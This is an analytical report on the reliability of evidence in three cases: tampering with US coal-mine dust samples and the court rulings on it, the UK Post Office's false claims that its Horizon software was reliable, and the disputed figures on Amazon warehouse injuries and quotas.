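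The operators replied that rough handling could produce the same circle. Stepping on the sampling hose or shutting a door on it sends a pulse of air back through the filter. Dropping the cassette or snapping its two halves together can also dislodge dust. Some batches had a shorter gap between the filter and the foil in front of it, which made the circle more likely. Damp dust was harder to dislodge than dry dust. Mines that differed in equipment, humidity and handling would therefore have different rates of circles even if nobody cheated.

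### The experiments

Both sides tested their theories in the laboratory. Virgil Marple, the government's main scientific expert, first concluded that the white centers "could only occur by an intentional act", but his first report had not considered blows to the hose. After learning from the operators' experts that such blows could cause white centers, he produced some by stepping hard on hoses and withdrew his conclusion. He still thought that causing them by accident would require "extreme mishandling".

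Richard Lee, a physicist working for the operators, generated more than 3,100 dust samples in a test tunnel, collected over 650 from mines, and knocked sampling units in various ways. Thaxton, who had decided every citation, examined Lee's experimental filters and judged that 105 had white centers. Impacts had caused 40 of them, so by his own criteria Thaxton would have cited filters that nobody had tampered with. In court another expert, Andrew McFarland, twice dropped a 31-pound toolbox on a hose and got a white center both times.

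These experiments showed that accidents can cause white centers, but not how often they do so in a working mine. Samples taken by MSHA's own inspectors were better evidence of that. Many also had white centers, and the number fell at about the same rate as among the companies' samples. The Labor Department's inspector general investigated the inspectors and found no misconduct.

### Why the government lost

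The rule forbade operators to "open or tamper with the seal" of a cassette or "alter the weight" of one. Administrative Law Judge James Broderick read it as covering only deliberate acts. He first held a trial on whether a white center alone proved that an operator had tampered, and ruled in 1993 that it did not. He then tried the 75 citations against one mine, Urling No. 1 in Pennsylvania, run by Keystone Coal Mining, a subsidiary of Rochester & Pittsburgh, and the government lost again in 1994.

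The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over MSHA's citations, upheld both rulings by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, *In re Contests of Respirable Dust Sample Alteration Citations*, Commissioners Doyle and Holen (1995) found serious weaknesses in the government's data. Thaxton had kept few records of his tests and had no written criteria for telling a normal filter from an abnormal one. When a filter was doubtful, he tended to cite it if the same operator had sent in other suspicious ones and to let it pass if not. This exaggerated the differences between mines, which the government was using as evidence. The comparison of the periods before and after March 1990 was also flawed because more than 1,000 of the mines appeared in only one of them.

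At the Urling mine, 74 of 173 filters (43%) had white centers before March 26, 1990, the date the government said the mine learned of the new policy. The rate at other mines was about 6%. After that date, only 1 of Urling's 552 filters had a white center. The government inferred from this drop that the company had stopped cheating once cheating no longer worked.

But Rochester & Pittsburgh's managers had known since early February that MSHA was investigating white centers, and by February 20 they knew that a federal prosecutor was involved. Cheats afraid of being caught would probably have stopped then, but Urling's rate of white centers, which was zero in three of the February sampling weeks, rose to 50% in the week of March 19. Broderick found several innocent changes that could have contributed to the later drop. Technicians began handling the pumps more carefully, new equipment on the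 mining machines made the dust damper, and Eget, the roughest handler, was off collection duty for a month with a bad back.

The company also blamed faulty cassettes, pointing out that half of those made on four days had white centers. This argument was weaker because, according to the government, other mines had used cassettes made on the same days and only 2.5% of theirs had the mark. The government's statistician said that something about the way this company handled its samples was different, but he could not tell from the numbers whether it was tampering.

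The separate samples that Urling and its sister mines submitted for quartz analysis might have settled the matter. The same people handled them and used the same equipment, but nobody had a reason to remove dust from them, because a quartz sample had to be heavy enough to be accepted. MSHA's computer records listed no white centers on any of them. However, the laboratory had destroyed the filters during the analysis without photographing them, and the government did not call as witnesses the employees who had looked at them. Broderick drew no conclusion from this evidence.

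Judge Broderick put more weight on the witnesses. Thirty-three current and former employees testified. Eget and Houck, the only two in the laboratory with much opportunity to tamper with samples, denied doing so, and Broderick believed them. He discounted the account of a former employee, Randy Thomas, who described tampering at the laboratory about fifteen years earlier.

### "Not proved" and "did not happen"

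The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit and lost again in August 1998. In Sentelle (1998), *Secretary of Labor v. Keystone Coal Mining Corp*, the court considered only whether a reasonable judge could have ruled as Broderick did. Judge David Sentelle wrote that "perhaps the Secretary is right" that tampering caused most of the white centers, and "perhaps she is not." The court said it might equally have upheld a ruling for the government.

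He used an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen to explain why a probability above 50% was not enough. Suppose that slightly more than half of the 1,000 people at a rodeo got in without paying. A spectator picked at random is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, but a court would not order that person to pay on this evidence alone, because it has no information about that specific person. Similarly, even if tampering had caused most of the white centers, the government still had to show that it had caused the ones on a given mine's filters.

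The tampering charge against Keystone is therefore unproven, but Broderick agreed with the government that a white center meant a loss of weight. Whether someone had blown the dust off or dropped a toolbox on the hose, the sample showed less dust than the filter had collected, making it inaccurate for protecting miners' health and for research.

The dissenting commissioner in Marks (1995) argued that the law should have treated them that way. He read "alter the weight" to include accidental changes. Under that reading, the government would have needed to prove only that the filter lost weight while the operator had it, and intent would have affected only the size of the penalty. The government had argued for this reading before the trial, but Broderick rejected it and the government did not appeal that decision, so neither the commission's majority nor the court ruled on it.

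Some operators were guilty despite the defeat. Peabody had pleaded guilty to offences that included forcing air into cassettes, and paid a $500,000 fine. Around the time of the citations, Time reported, two consultants, 41 executives and 33 companies agreed to plead guilty over a scheme with a testing laboratory to fabricate results. Broderick kept most of this evidence out of the first trial, and the commission agreed with him that one operator's guilt does not prove another's. That rule is fair for deciding who should pay a penalty, but someone estimating how far to trust the industry's dust data as a whole has good reason to count the guilty pleas.

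### What the miners said

The *Courier-Journal* had published its series four months before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Harris and Dunlop had interviewed 255 working and retired miners, and 234 said that they routinely falsified dust tests or had watched others do so. The other 21 said they knew of no cheating.

The finding that 92% had seen cheating applies only to the miners interviewed, not to American miners in general. All the interviews took place in the Appalachian coalfields, many of the miners had black lung, and the lead article does not explain how the reporters found them. Sick miners had more reason to talk and to blame their employers. Nineteen former employees of Shamrock Coal were suing over the tests. The industry rejected the miners' accounts. Bruce Watzman of the National Mining Association called descriptions of routinely dusty mines "hearsay", and industry representatives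 attributed most miners' lung disease to smoking.

Many of the miners admitted that they had taken part in cheating on the dust tests. Twenty-five former mine owners and managers also admitted to cheating, and said they did it because honest testing would have put them at a disadvantage against competitors. They had little to gain from saying so. Gordon Couch, Shamrock's safety director for fifteen years, said that dust control "just wasn't part of the calculation". Miners said they went along with the cheating because they feared the mine would close or they would lose their jobs.

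The reporters also analysed more than 7 million government records, which did not depend on anyone's memory. They found that in 1997, at about half of the country's underground coal mines, at least 15% of the samples from working areas contained almost no dust. Experts told them that such samples must be fraudulent. J. Davitt McAteer, the head of MSHA, agreed that operators were still submitting large numbers of inaccurate samples. This evidence corroborates the miners' main claim, but it cannot show who cheated or how much dust there really was.

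Other miners gave similar accounts, including in formal testimony. Bruce Vickers worked at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010. He told investigators that when it was his turn to wear a pump, managers had him sit in the fresh-air tunnel while someone else did his work, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

### The Armstrong Coal prosecution

In July 2018 a federal grand jury in Kentucky charged eight former supervisors and safety officials of Armstrong Coal, which had gone bankrupt the year before, with conspiring to defraud MSHA. The indictment accused them of having sampling equipment moved into clean air and of sending workers without monitors into the dirtiest jobs (Insurance Journal, 2018). These allegations closely resembled what miners had told the *Courier-Journal* twenty years earlier. In early 2019 prosecutors added a ninth defendant,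 Glendal "Buddy" Hardison, who had run all the company's western Kentucky mines. The grand jury also charged all nine with making false statements about the tests required every 60 days (Occupational Health & Safety, *Ninth Former Armstrong Coal Official Charged in Kentucky Case*, 2019).

Unlike in the white center cases, the prosecutors had whistleblowers and contradictions in the company's own paperwork. Russell Coleman, the US attorney, said that some test results came from days when the mines were not open, WOUB reported. Investigators can check for this by comparing sampling dates with working days, without relying on a theory about how dust behaves on a filter.

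Five of the nine reached plea agreements that spared them felony charges. A jury acquitted the other four, including Hardison, in November 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Acquits 4 Coal Officials in Dust Collection Tampering Trial* (2021). Their lawyers had argued that none of the four took part in rigging the pumps. The jury could accept this defence without deciding that the samples were accurate. A miner and a foreman can rig a pump without an explicit order from a manager further up, so prosecutors can have good evidence that samples were false and still fail to convict the people in charge.

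### Disease as an outside check

The law was meant to let miners work a full career without getting black lung. If the legal dust limit had been safe and mine air had been as clean as the samples indicated, the disease should have almost disappeared. It became much rarer for a time but then returned, most severely in central Appalachia (eastern Kentucky, southwestern Virginia and West Virginia).

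In 2018, David Blackley and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, published black lung rates based on chest X-rays from a federal screening programme for miners. Among those with at least 25 years in the mines, more than 10% nationwide and 20.6% in central Appalachia had the disease. In a separate paper that year, they reported 416 cases of progressive massive fibrosis, the most severe form, at three clinics in the region between 2013 and 2017. In August 2026, NIOSH put the black lung rate at 32.5% for central Appalachian miners with 25 or more years underground, the highest since 1978, according to WKMS's *High rates of black lung disease have coal miner advocates demanding action* (2026).

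The X-rays are valuable because the mine operators did not produce them. Nearly all the miners in the 2018 figures had worked only while the 2.0 milligram limit was in force, so dust from before the 1969 Act cannot explain their illness. Either they had breathed more dust than the law allowed, or the legal amount was harmful.

The X-rays cannot show how much each of these contributed, mainly because of silica. Companies have mined out most of Appalachia's thick coal seams, and to reach the thin ones miners cut through sandstone, which releases silica dust. KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort* reported that NIOSH research suggests silica is about 20 times as toxic as coal dust. A sample taken honestly could therefore meet the general dust limit even if the air was dangerous. Miners also began working longer hours, and an eight-hour sample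 does not cover a ten-hour shift.

The disease's fall and later rise give reason to doubt that cheating was the only cause. Miners said the cheating had gone on since the 1970s. If it was about as common throughout, it cannot explain why the disease declined until about 1999 and then more than doubled. Changes in the rock and the working day fit that timing better, although false samples could have hidden the growing danger from regulators.

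Black lung usually takes many years to develop, which makes it even harder to connect the disease to particular samples. An X-ray from 2017 reflects dust from the 1980s and 1990s as well as more recent exposure, often at several companies. Screening is also largely voluntary, and miners who come forward may be sicker or healthier than the rest. British miners, who worked in government-owned mines where cheating was rare, had a lower rate of black lung, and Harris and Dunlop cited this as evidence that fraud was making American miners ill. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries' mines also differed in other ways.

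### Monitors that are harder to cheat

McAteer's agency wanted its inspectors to eventually supervise every dust test, but he told CBS News that it "can't have inspectors at the mine every day." Since February 2016, the government has instead required underground coal mines to use continuous personal dust monitors for miners in the dustiest jobs. The monitor collects dust on a small filter at the tip of a vibrating tube. As the filter gets heavier, the tube vibrates more slowly, and the monitor calculates the weight of the dust from the change. The miner can read the result during the shift, and the operator must send the data to MSHA electronically within 24 hours.

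The monitor weighs the dust while the miner is wearing it, so an operator can no longer blow dust off a filter before mailing it or fill one from a coffee can. It also takes a series of readings through the shift, which is harder to fake convincingly than a single total. But it measures only the air around it, so if a foreman hangs it in the fresh-air tunnel, it will record clean air. The 2014 rule that introduced the monitors also made it harder to stage a quiet day for the test, by requiring mines to sample for the full shift and at near-normal production, but the companies still do the sampling.

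The monitors do not measure silica, the more dangerous dust, separately, so mines still need laboratory analysis for it. In 2024 MSHA halved the silica limit for coal mines to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, the level already in force in other industries. Coal companies were to comply from April 2025, but a federal appeals court put the rule on hold while it considered the mining industry's challenge. In April 2026 the agency announced an indefinite delay. By November it had proposed a revision that would keep the 50-microgram limit but change how mines must monitor exposure and protect workers, according to Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*. Brendan Muckian-Bates, a policy analyst at the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, said the changes could substantially weaken the protections that support the limit.

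## The Post Office's claim that its Horizon software was reliable

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, had no independent way to check Horizon, the computer system that kept their branch accounts. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the state-owned Post Office held them responsible and prosecuted many of them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous eleven years.

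Horizon handled stamps and pensions, but other people's liberty depended on the complex system the Post Office was vouching for. The evidence that the system failed was in technical logs that those people could not see.

### Two claims about Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000 and replaced the first version, now called Legacy Horizon, with Horizon Online in 2010. The technology company Fujitsu ran both. Horizon recorded every transaction at the counter. At the end of each trading period, usually four or five weeks, it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the subpostmaster compared this with what was there. Subpostmasters had to pay for any shortfall themselves unless the Post Office issued a correction.

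In 2015, after the BBC programme *Panorama* covered the subpostmasters' complaints, the Post Office said publicly that Horizon was "robust and effective". It also said there was no evidence that anyone had altered branch transactions remotely, and that recorded transactions "cannot be edited".

"Robust" on its own is close to puffery. For the later lawsuit, the two sides agreed on a version that a court could test, whether Horizon was "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches". The remote access claim, that only a branch could change its own accounts, is a safeguard claim, and a single remote change disproves it. This claim mattered a great deal to the subpostmasters because, if it was true and the software was sound, a shortfall had to be their mistake or theft.

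Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, asked about remote access in January 2015, before appearing in front of a parliamentary committee. "What is the true answer?" she wrote to two colleagues, adding that she needed "to say no it is not possible". The question passed through several people, and one of them drafted the incorrect reply that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could edit transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

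### The error logs

Alan Bates and 554 other current and former subpostmasters sued the Post Office in the High Court. The trial about the software ran from March to July 2019. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, treated two kinds of Fujitsu record as the most important documents in the case. One was the PEAK, an incident record to which engineers added dated notes as they investigated a problem, and the other was the Known Error Log, which described faults Fujitsu had met before. The engineers wrote these notes as they worked and without a lawsuit in mind, so the notes have much the same value as the transcripts of AI agents.

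The Post Office at first said it did not have to disclose the logs, and at one stage called such documents irrelevant. The experts eventually received thousands of them, but other material kept arriving late. During a break in the trial, the Post Office produced over 2,000 documents. It said they were about ten years old and came from a forgotten Fujitsu server, but one dated from August 2018. About 5,000 more known-error entries emerged in October 2019, after the hearings had ended, and the experts never examined them. A Fujitsu witness said that 1,491 others had been deleted. Fraser also noted that the claimants had complained repeatedly about disclosure but, with one exception, had not made the formal applications that could have forced it.

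The engineers' notes were much more reliable than the labels they chose when closing an incident. In November 2013 a subpostmaster reported losses that jumped from £2,000 to £4,000 and once reached £8,000. The Post Office's own auditors visited the branch and ruled out user error, and a Fujitsu engineer recorded this in the notes. Another engineer, Anne Chambers, then closed the incident as "no fault in product" and attributed it to the user. A count of software faults based on closing labels would therefore have missed this one.

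Even a complete set of logs undercounts faults, because it contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 to a second branch she ran. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her £24,000 short on paper. When Fujitsu searched its data, it found 112 occurrences of the same bug at 88 branches over the previous five years, but its support centre had received one call about the bug.

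### One bug, from the first record to the branch account

The experts' list of bugs includes one named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, also in Scotland. Branches can divide their cash and stock into separate units, and the counters exchange messages so that each has the same records. A fault in the underlying software sometimes blocked the exchange. With £2,490, the sum in one call to the helpdesk in October 2005, the bug could create a shortfall as follows:

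1. The subpostmaster transfers £2,490 from one unit to another.
2. The receiving counter does not show the transfer, so the subpostmaster enters it again.
3. The first transfer reappears, usually the next day. The accounts now record £4,980 arriving, although only £2,490 did.
4. At the end of the period Horizon expects cash that never existed, and it reports a shortfall of £2,490.

At Callendar Square, the discrepancy was over £6,400. Helpdesk staff agreed that Horizon had a "navigation problem", but the Post Office team responsible would not let the subpostmaster move the sum into a suspense account while the matter was unresolved. Fujitsu's internal records of the bug differ sharply from what subpostmasters and their lawyers heard about it.

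| Date | Inside Fujitsu | What others heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Staff record similar problems in November 2000 and February 2003 | No known notice to subpostmasters |
| September 2005 | An engineer notes that a few such errors "seem to occur every week at different sites" | No known notice to subpostmasters |
| November 2005 to February 2006 | Staff presume that software is the root cause; Chambers writes that the problem "has been around for years" | In January the helpdesk tells the Callendar Square subpostmaster that there is no system problem |
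| March 2006 | Fujitsu distributes a fix | No known notice to subpostmasters |
| December 2015 | Chambers's spreadsheet lists 30 affected branches, 19 with mismatched accounts | In letters of 2016 and 2019, the Post Office's solicitors say that Fujitsu discovered the bug in 2005 and that it affected one branch |

Fraser accepted that the Post Office's lawyers could not have known about the spreadsheet until early 2019. They disclosed it seven working days before the trial.

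The Post Office told the court that it was unnecessary and inappropriate to notify subpostmasters, because staff routinely detected and corrected such errors. Fraser called this "simply extraordinary". In 2004 one subpostmaster waited two months for the Post Office to correct a £22,290 discrepancy after Horizon recorded transfers twice, and there is no sign in the record that anyone mentioned a software bug. A subpostmaster who isn't told the reason for a correction has no reason to suspect the software the next time money goes missing.

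### The 2010 meeting

The notes of a meeting in about September 2010 are stronger evidence of what people at both companies knew. Horizon Online had a bug that appeared when a subpostmaster found a discrepancy at the end of a period and pressed "cancel" at a particular screen. Horizon then set the discrepancy to zero in the branch's records but left it in the Post Office's central accounts, so the branch appeared to balance when it did not. The bug affected about 40 branches, with a total loss of around £20,000.

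Ten people attended, including Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, and Andrew Winn from the Post Office's finance team. They listed a "potential impact upon ongoing legal cases" among the consequences of the bug becoming known, and worried that branches would have "ammunition to blame Horizon". They also discussed having Fujitsu write a new figure into each branch's account, and the notes mention the "moral implications of Post Office changing branch data without informing the branch". So at least one Post Office employee had reason to know that remote changes were possible, five years before the company told the public that nobody could edit recorded transactions.

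The secrecy may also have been meant to prevent fraud. Torstein Godeseth, a Fujitsu witness, said there was a fear that dishonest subpostmasters would exploit the bug, which usually hid losses and so worked in the branch's favour. Fraser still thought there could be "no proper explanation" for hiding a bug while courts were deciding cases that depended on Horizon's data.

That same year Jenkins gave expert evidence in the prosecution of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster from West Byfleet in Surrey, and a jury convicted her. The cancel-button bug cannot have caused her shortfall, because her branch was using Legacy Horizon at the time. But the bug was still relevant to how much a jury should trust general assurances about the system.

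### Richard Roll's evidence

Richard Roll worked from 2001 to 2004 in the Fujitsu team that handled problems the ordinary helpdesks could not solve. By the time of the trial he was a podiatrist with his own clinic and no stake in the case. He said software faults and corrupted data regularly caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that when his team could not find a cause, "it was assumed that the postmaster was to blame". He also said Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

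In November 2018 Stephen Parker, who ran the team, replied in a witness statement that Roll's account of Fujitsu's powers was "inaccurate and misleading". Roll then made a second statement explaining how engineers used a central server to reach the branch counter and insert transactions there. On 29 January 2019 Parker confirmed this was possible and said Roll's first statement had been unclear. Godeseth confirmed that a transaction inserted this way would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

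Parker admitted under cross-examination that he knew of the power when he signed the first statement, and said he had meant only that such changes were not frequent. Fraser rejected this explanation because Parker had denied that Fujitsu had the power at all. Parker's team had also searched the logs to count insertions, but left out "RiposteImport", one of the commands engineers used for insertions.

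Parker prepared a spreadsheet to show that Roll rarely dealt with software errors. It left out cases closed under several labels, including "Administrative Response". Engineers had used that label in 1999 for a discrepancy of more than £1 million, which they attributed in the notes to "a known software error".

English judges usually prefer documents to old memories, and Roll was recalling work from fifteen years earlier. Fraser accepted his evidence because the logs supported it, but he did not accept all of it. Roll said the work happened "frequently", but Fraser held that nobody could now tell how often that was. He also gave no weight to Roll's belief that the threat of financial penalties had influenced the team.

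The remote-access claim was therefore false. Fraser did not decide whether anyone at the Post Office had lied. The Post Office's barrister had told an earlier hearing that very few people at the company knew Fujitsu had this access, and that the people who wrote the denials believed them. Fraser thought Fujitsu might have misled the Post Office, but said the Post Office should have found out the truth before making public statements. The Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, had raised concerns about Fujitsu's access rights in 2011.

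### From single bugs to the whole system

The two sides' computing experts used different methods. Jason Coyne, for the subpostmasters, searched the logs for bugs and for signs that they had affected branch accounts. He found 29 bugs and thought 21 of them had a lasting effect. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, relied more on statistics. He estimated how much harm the bugs could have done across the network, and treated errors as "transient" if the Post Office later corrected them. Even so, he had accepted 11 bugs by the end of the trial, compared with the two that the Post Office had acknowledged before the lawsuit.

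The Post Office argued that faults affected only a tiny fraction of Horizon's transactions. That was probably true, but it does little to show what caused a particular shortfall. Suppose that bugs create a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts. With 11,500 branches, there would be about fourteen false shortfalls a year. The Post Office chose which branches to prosecute from those with shortfalls, and all fourteen would be among them. Fraser made a similar point, saying that a rare error is "cold comfort" to the person whose account is £25,000 short.

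Worden calculated that mistaken corrections cost a branch at most £2 a month on average, but an average that low can hide losses of thousands of pounds at a few branches if most lost nothing.

All large programs have bugs, so a list of them does not prove that a system is unreliable. Fraser also looked at whether Horizon's safeguards caught the bugs. The experts agreed that its automatic checks had failed in the past, and that subpostmasters could not identify some causes of shortfalls from the reports available to them. Several bugs had lasted for years. When engineers could not explain faults, they had blamed users, so the incident process sometimes concealed bugs it should have revealed.

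He concluded that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust". The first version of Horizon Online was slightly better but still had many bugs, and the version in use since 2017 was far more robust. He found a material risk that both earlier versions had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

The parties settled in December 2019. The Post Office paid about £58 million, most of which covered legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. No judge went on to determine what had caused each claimant's shortfall.

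### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until its repeal, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer was operating properly. Computer Weekly reported that the presumption followed a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

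The defence can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The side relying on the evidence must then prove that the software worked, the Expert Witness Institute explains. But a subpostmaster needed evidence of a malfunction to do this, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's logs.

Angela Burke's experience shows how hard it was to find such evidence elsewhere. During a national outage in May 2016 she paid a customer £150, and Horizon lost the record. She traced the customer, went with him to his bank and got a copy of the statement showing the withdrawal. The Post Office then corrected her account. Few subpostmasters could have done this for a shortfall spread over months of transactions.

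In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* invited proposals for reform. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, had called the presumption that computers work correctly increasingly unfit. Fraser warned that there was no simple replacement. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer and longtime campaigner for reform, proposed a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers.

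Requiring prosecutors to show that a system is reliable would help only if courts demanded the right kind of proof. The Post Office could have cited Horizon's independent audits and industry accreditations, as it did in its 2015 statement. Requiring the Post Office to disclose the known-error log would have helped the defendants more.

### The convictions

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions referred to it by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The court held in *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems to defendants, which made fair trials impossible where the case depended on Horizon's data. It also held, as a separate and more serious ground, that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience.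 In the three appeals that failed, Horizon's reliability was not essential to the convictions.

According to the judgment, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned the Post Office in 2013 that Jenkins had known of bugs in Horizon and had not mentioned them in expert evidence.

Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in May 2024 with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. Neither the Act nor the appeal established that a bug caused any particular shortfall. Nobody may ever know the cause in many cases, as with the white centers on the coal filters. But in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt, so this uncertainty was a reason to acquit.

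### What the public inquiry added

The High Court could consider only the evidence the two sides presented. Fujitsu was not a party. The Post Office did not call Jenkins, although several of its witnesses and its expert had relied on information from him. Nobody from the 2015 email chain about remote access testified. Fraser left the question of exactly who knew what, and when, to later trials that never took place.

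A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, examined that question. The government set it up in September 2020 and gave it statutory powers in 2021. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. Jenkins and Vennells testified. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reported that Vennells said she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of a conspiracy.

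Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It deals mainly with compensation and the harm to subpostmasters, and he found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. His preliminary view was that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Legacy Horizon was capable of error, yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). "Knew or should have known" covers both lying and carelessness, and Williams left the question of which individuals were to blame to later volumes.

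Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's top lawyer during the High Court case, lives in Australia and refused to give oral evidence to the inquiry, even by video. Williams said he had no adequate means of compelling her and would compare her written statement with documents from the time. In 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred her to a disciplinary tribunal for failing to cooperate, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

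Both companies have abandoned the position they took at the trial, during which the Post Office applied unsuccessfully to have Fraser removed as judge. In a July 2025 statement, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised without reservation and said the company "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). Later that year, in *We apologise unreservedly*, Railton said that over £1.2 billion in compensation had been paid to 9,100 people. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, apologised to a committee of MPs in January 2024 and said the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation.

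Sir Wyn Williams said in July 2026 that the remaining five volumes were still some months from publication (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The police are waiting for the final report before recommending any charges to prosecutors, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal). In mid-2025 the police were investigating more than 45 people and had identified seven main suspects, according to *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* (NZ Herald).

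## Amazon's warehouse injury claims

A Washington State judge and the majority staff of a Senate committee had evidence from the same internal Amazon studies, but they disagreed about whether the pace of work in the company's warehouses injures people. In July 2024 the judge dismissed four safety citations that the state's regulator had issued to Amazon. Five months later the committee's majority staff concluded that Amazon knew speed was hurting its workers and had rejected ways to prevent the injuries.

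The Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee's staff report *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) disputes three of Amazon's claims: that its injury rates are close to the industry average, that its workers have no quotas, and that working faster does not cause injuries.

### What the committee had to work with

Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's chairman, opened the investigation in June 2023. Amazon then had over 740,000 people working in more than 1,000 US warehouses. Nearly 500 current and former workers sent in their stories. Committee staff interviewed 135 workers and collected over 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them.

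Amazon supplied 285 documents, almost half of them training materials for first-aid staff. It also sent 26 letters, arranged a briefing by an ergonomics manager and gave tours of two sites, but it provided no emails. The company said it had shared "thousands of pages", which could be consistent with the count of 285 documents because their serial numbers run past 4,300.

The committee used its subpoena power that year to get documents from a hospital network, but did not use it to seek more from Amazon. Staff blamed "political headwinds", according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a news story on Sanders's website.

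The committee learned of the most important documents through the Washington case, in which an Amazon employee testified about two internal studies, Project Soteria and Project Elderwand. Committee staff found the testimony and asked for the exhibits by name. Amazon sent eight internal documents but not the underlying data.

### The injury rate and the comparison group

US employers must record any work injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted work, a job transfer or medical treatment beyond first aid. Regulators turn the count into a rate:

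recordable injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time employees, who together work about 200,000 hours a year. A warehouse with 65 injuries in 2 million hours of work has a rate of 6.5.

In 2023 the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses was 6.54. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated an average of 4.8 for all US warehouses. Amazon compared itself with warehouses that had at least 1,000 employees, which had a higher average.

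| Year | Amazon's warehouses | US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's injury rate was higher every year, even though the company was mostly comparing itself with its own warehouses. In 2023 it ran 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses and employed nearly 80% of the people who worked in them. The other 251 Amazon warehouses in the staff's analysis were too small to belong to this group.

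Amazon replied that using any other category would be misleading because the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But most of those buildings could still have fewer than 1,000. Comparing Amazon's large sites with other companies' large sites, and its small sites with their small sites, would be fairer than either side's test.

The company also points out that its rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. That is accurate, but the 2023 rate is almost the same as the 2020 rate, so the lasting improvement came in the first year of the pandemic. The 2019 rate was also unusually high, at 24% above the 2017 rate, and the fall from 2017 to 2023 was only about 10%.

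Even the average for all warehouses understates the gap, because Amazon's own injuries raise it. If *s* is Amazon's share of all hours worked, *R* its injury rate and *B* the rate at everyone else's warehouses, then:

average = *sR* + (1 − *s*)*B*

If Amazon's injury rate were 6.5, the other companies' rate were 3.5, and Amazon accounted for half the hours worked, the average would be 5.0. Amazon would be 30% above the average but 86% above the other companies.

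With the real figures, 6.54 is 36% above the bureau's average of 4.8. The staff put the gap at 31%, citing injury data that companies file with OSHA. They also used those filings to calculate a rate for all non-Amazon warehouses, and found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that in each year from 2017 to 2023.

The formula allows a rough check on the "nearly double" claim. In the letter opening the investigation, reprinted in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, Sanders put Amazon's share of US warehouse workers at a little over a third. If the share was 35%, the other companies' rate was about 3.9 and Amazon's was roughly 70% higher. That is a large gap, but a near doubling would require a share of about 45%. The difference may arise because the OSHA filings and the bureau's survey do not cover exactly the same sites.

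In September 2024 Amazon's lawyers told the committee that its injury rates "are generally lower than the relevant industry averages". This was false for warehouses. Amazon reports a 2023 injury rate of 6.3 in its delivery business, against an industry average of 9.7, but the committee staff's comparison left that business out.

### Quotas

Amazon has repeatedly denied having quotas, though its wording has varied. In 2022 the company said, "It's a misconception that Amazon has quotas. We do not." In 2023 it said it did not require employees to meet "specific productivity speeds or targets", and in June 2024 it said it had no "fixed quotas".

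One worker gave the committee a photograph of a warehouse whiteboard that listed expected rates of 250 small boxes or 600 heat-sealed envelopes an hour. At 600 an hour, a worker seals an envelope every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Committee staff saw a similar board on a tour of a Maryland warehouse. In jobs with numeric rates, an automated system issues disciplinary write-ups to the slowest 5% of workers, a threshold Amazon confirmed by letter. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

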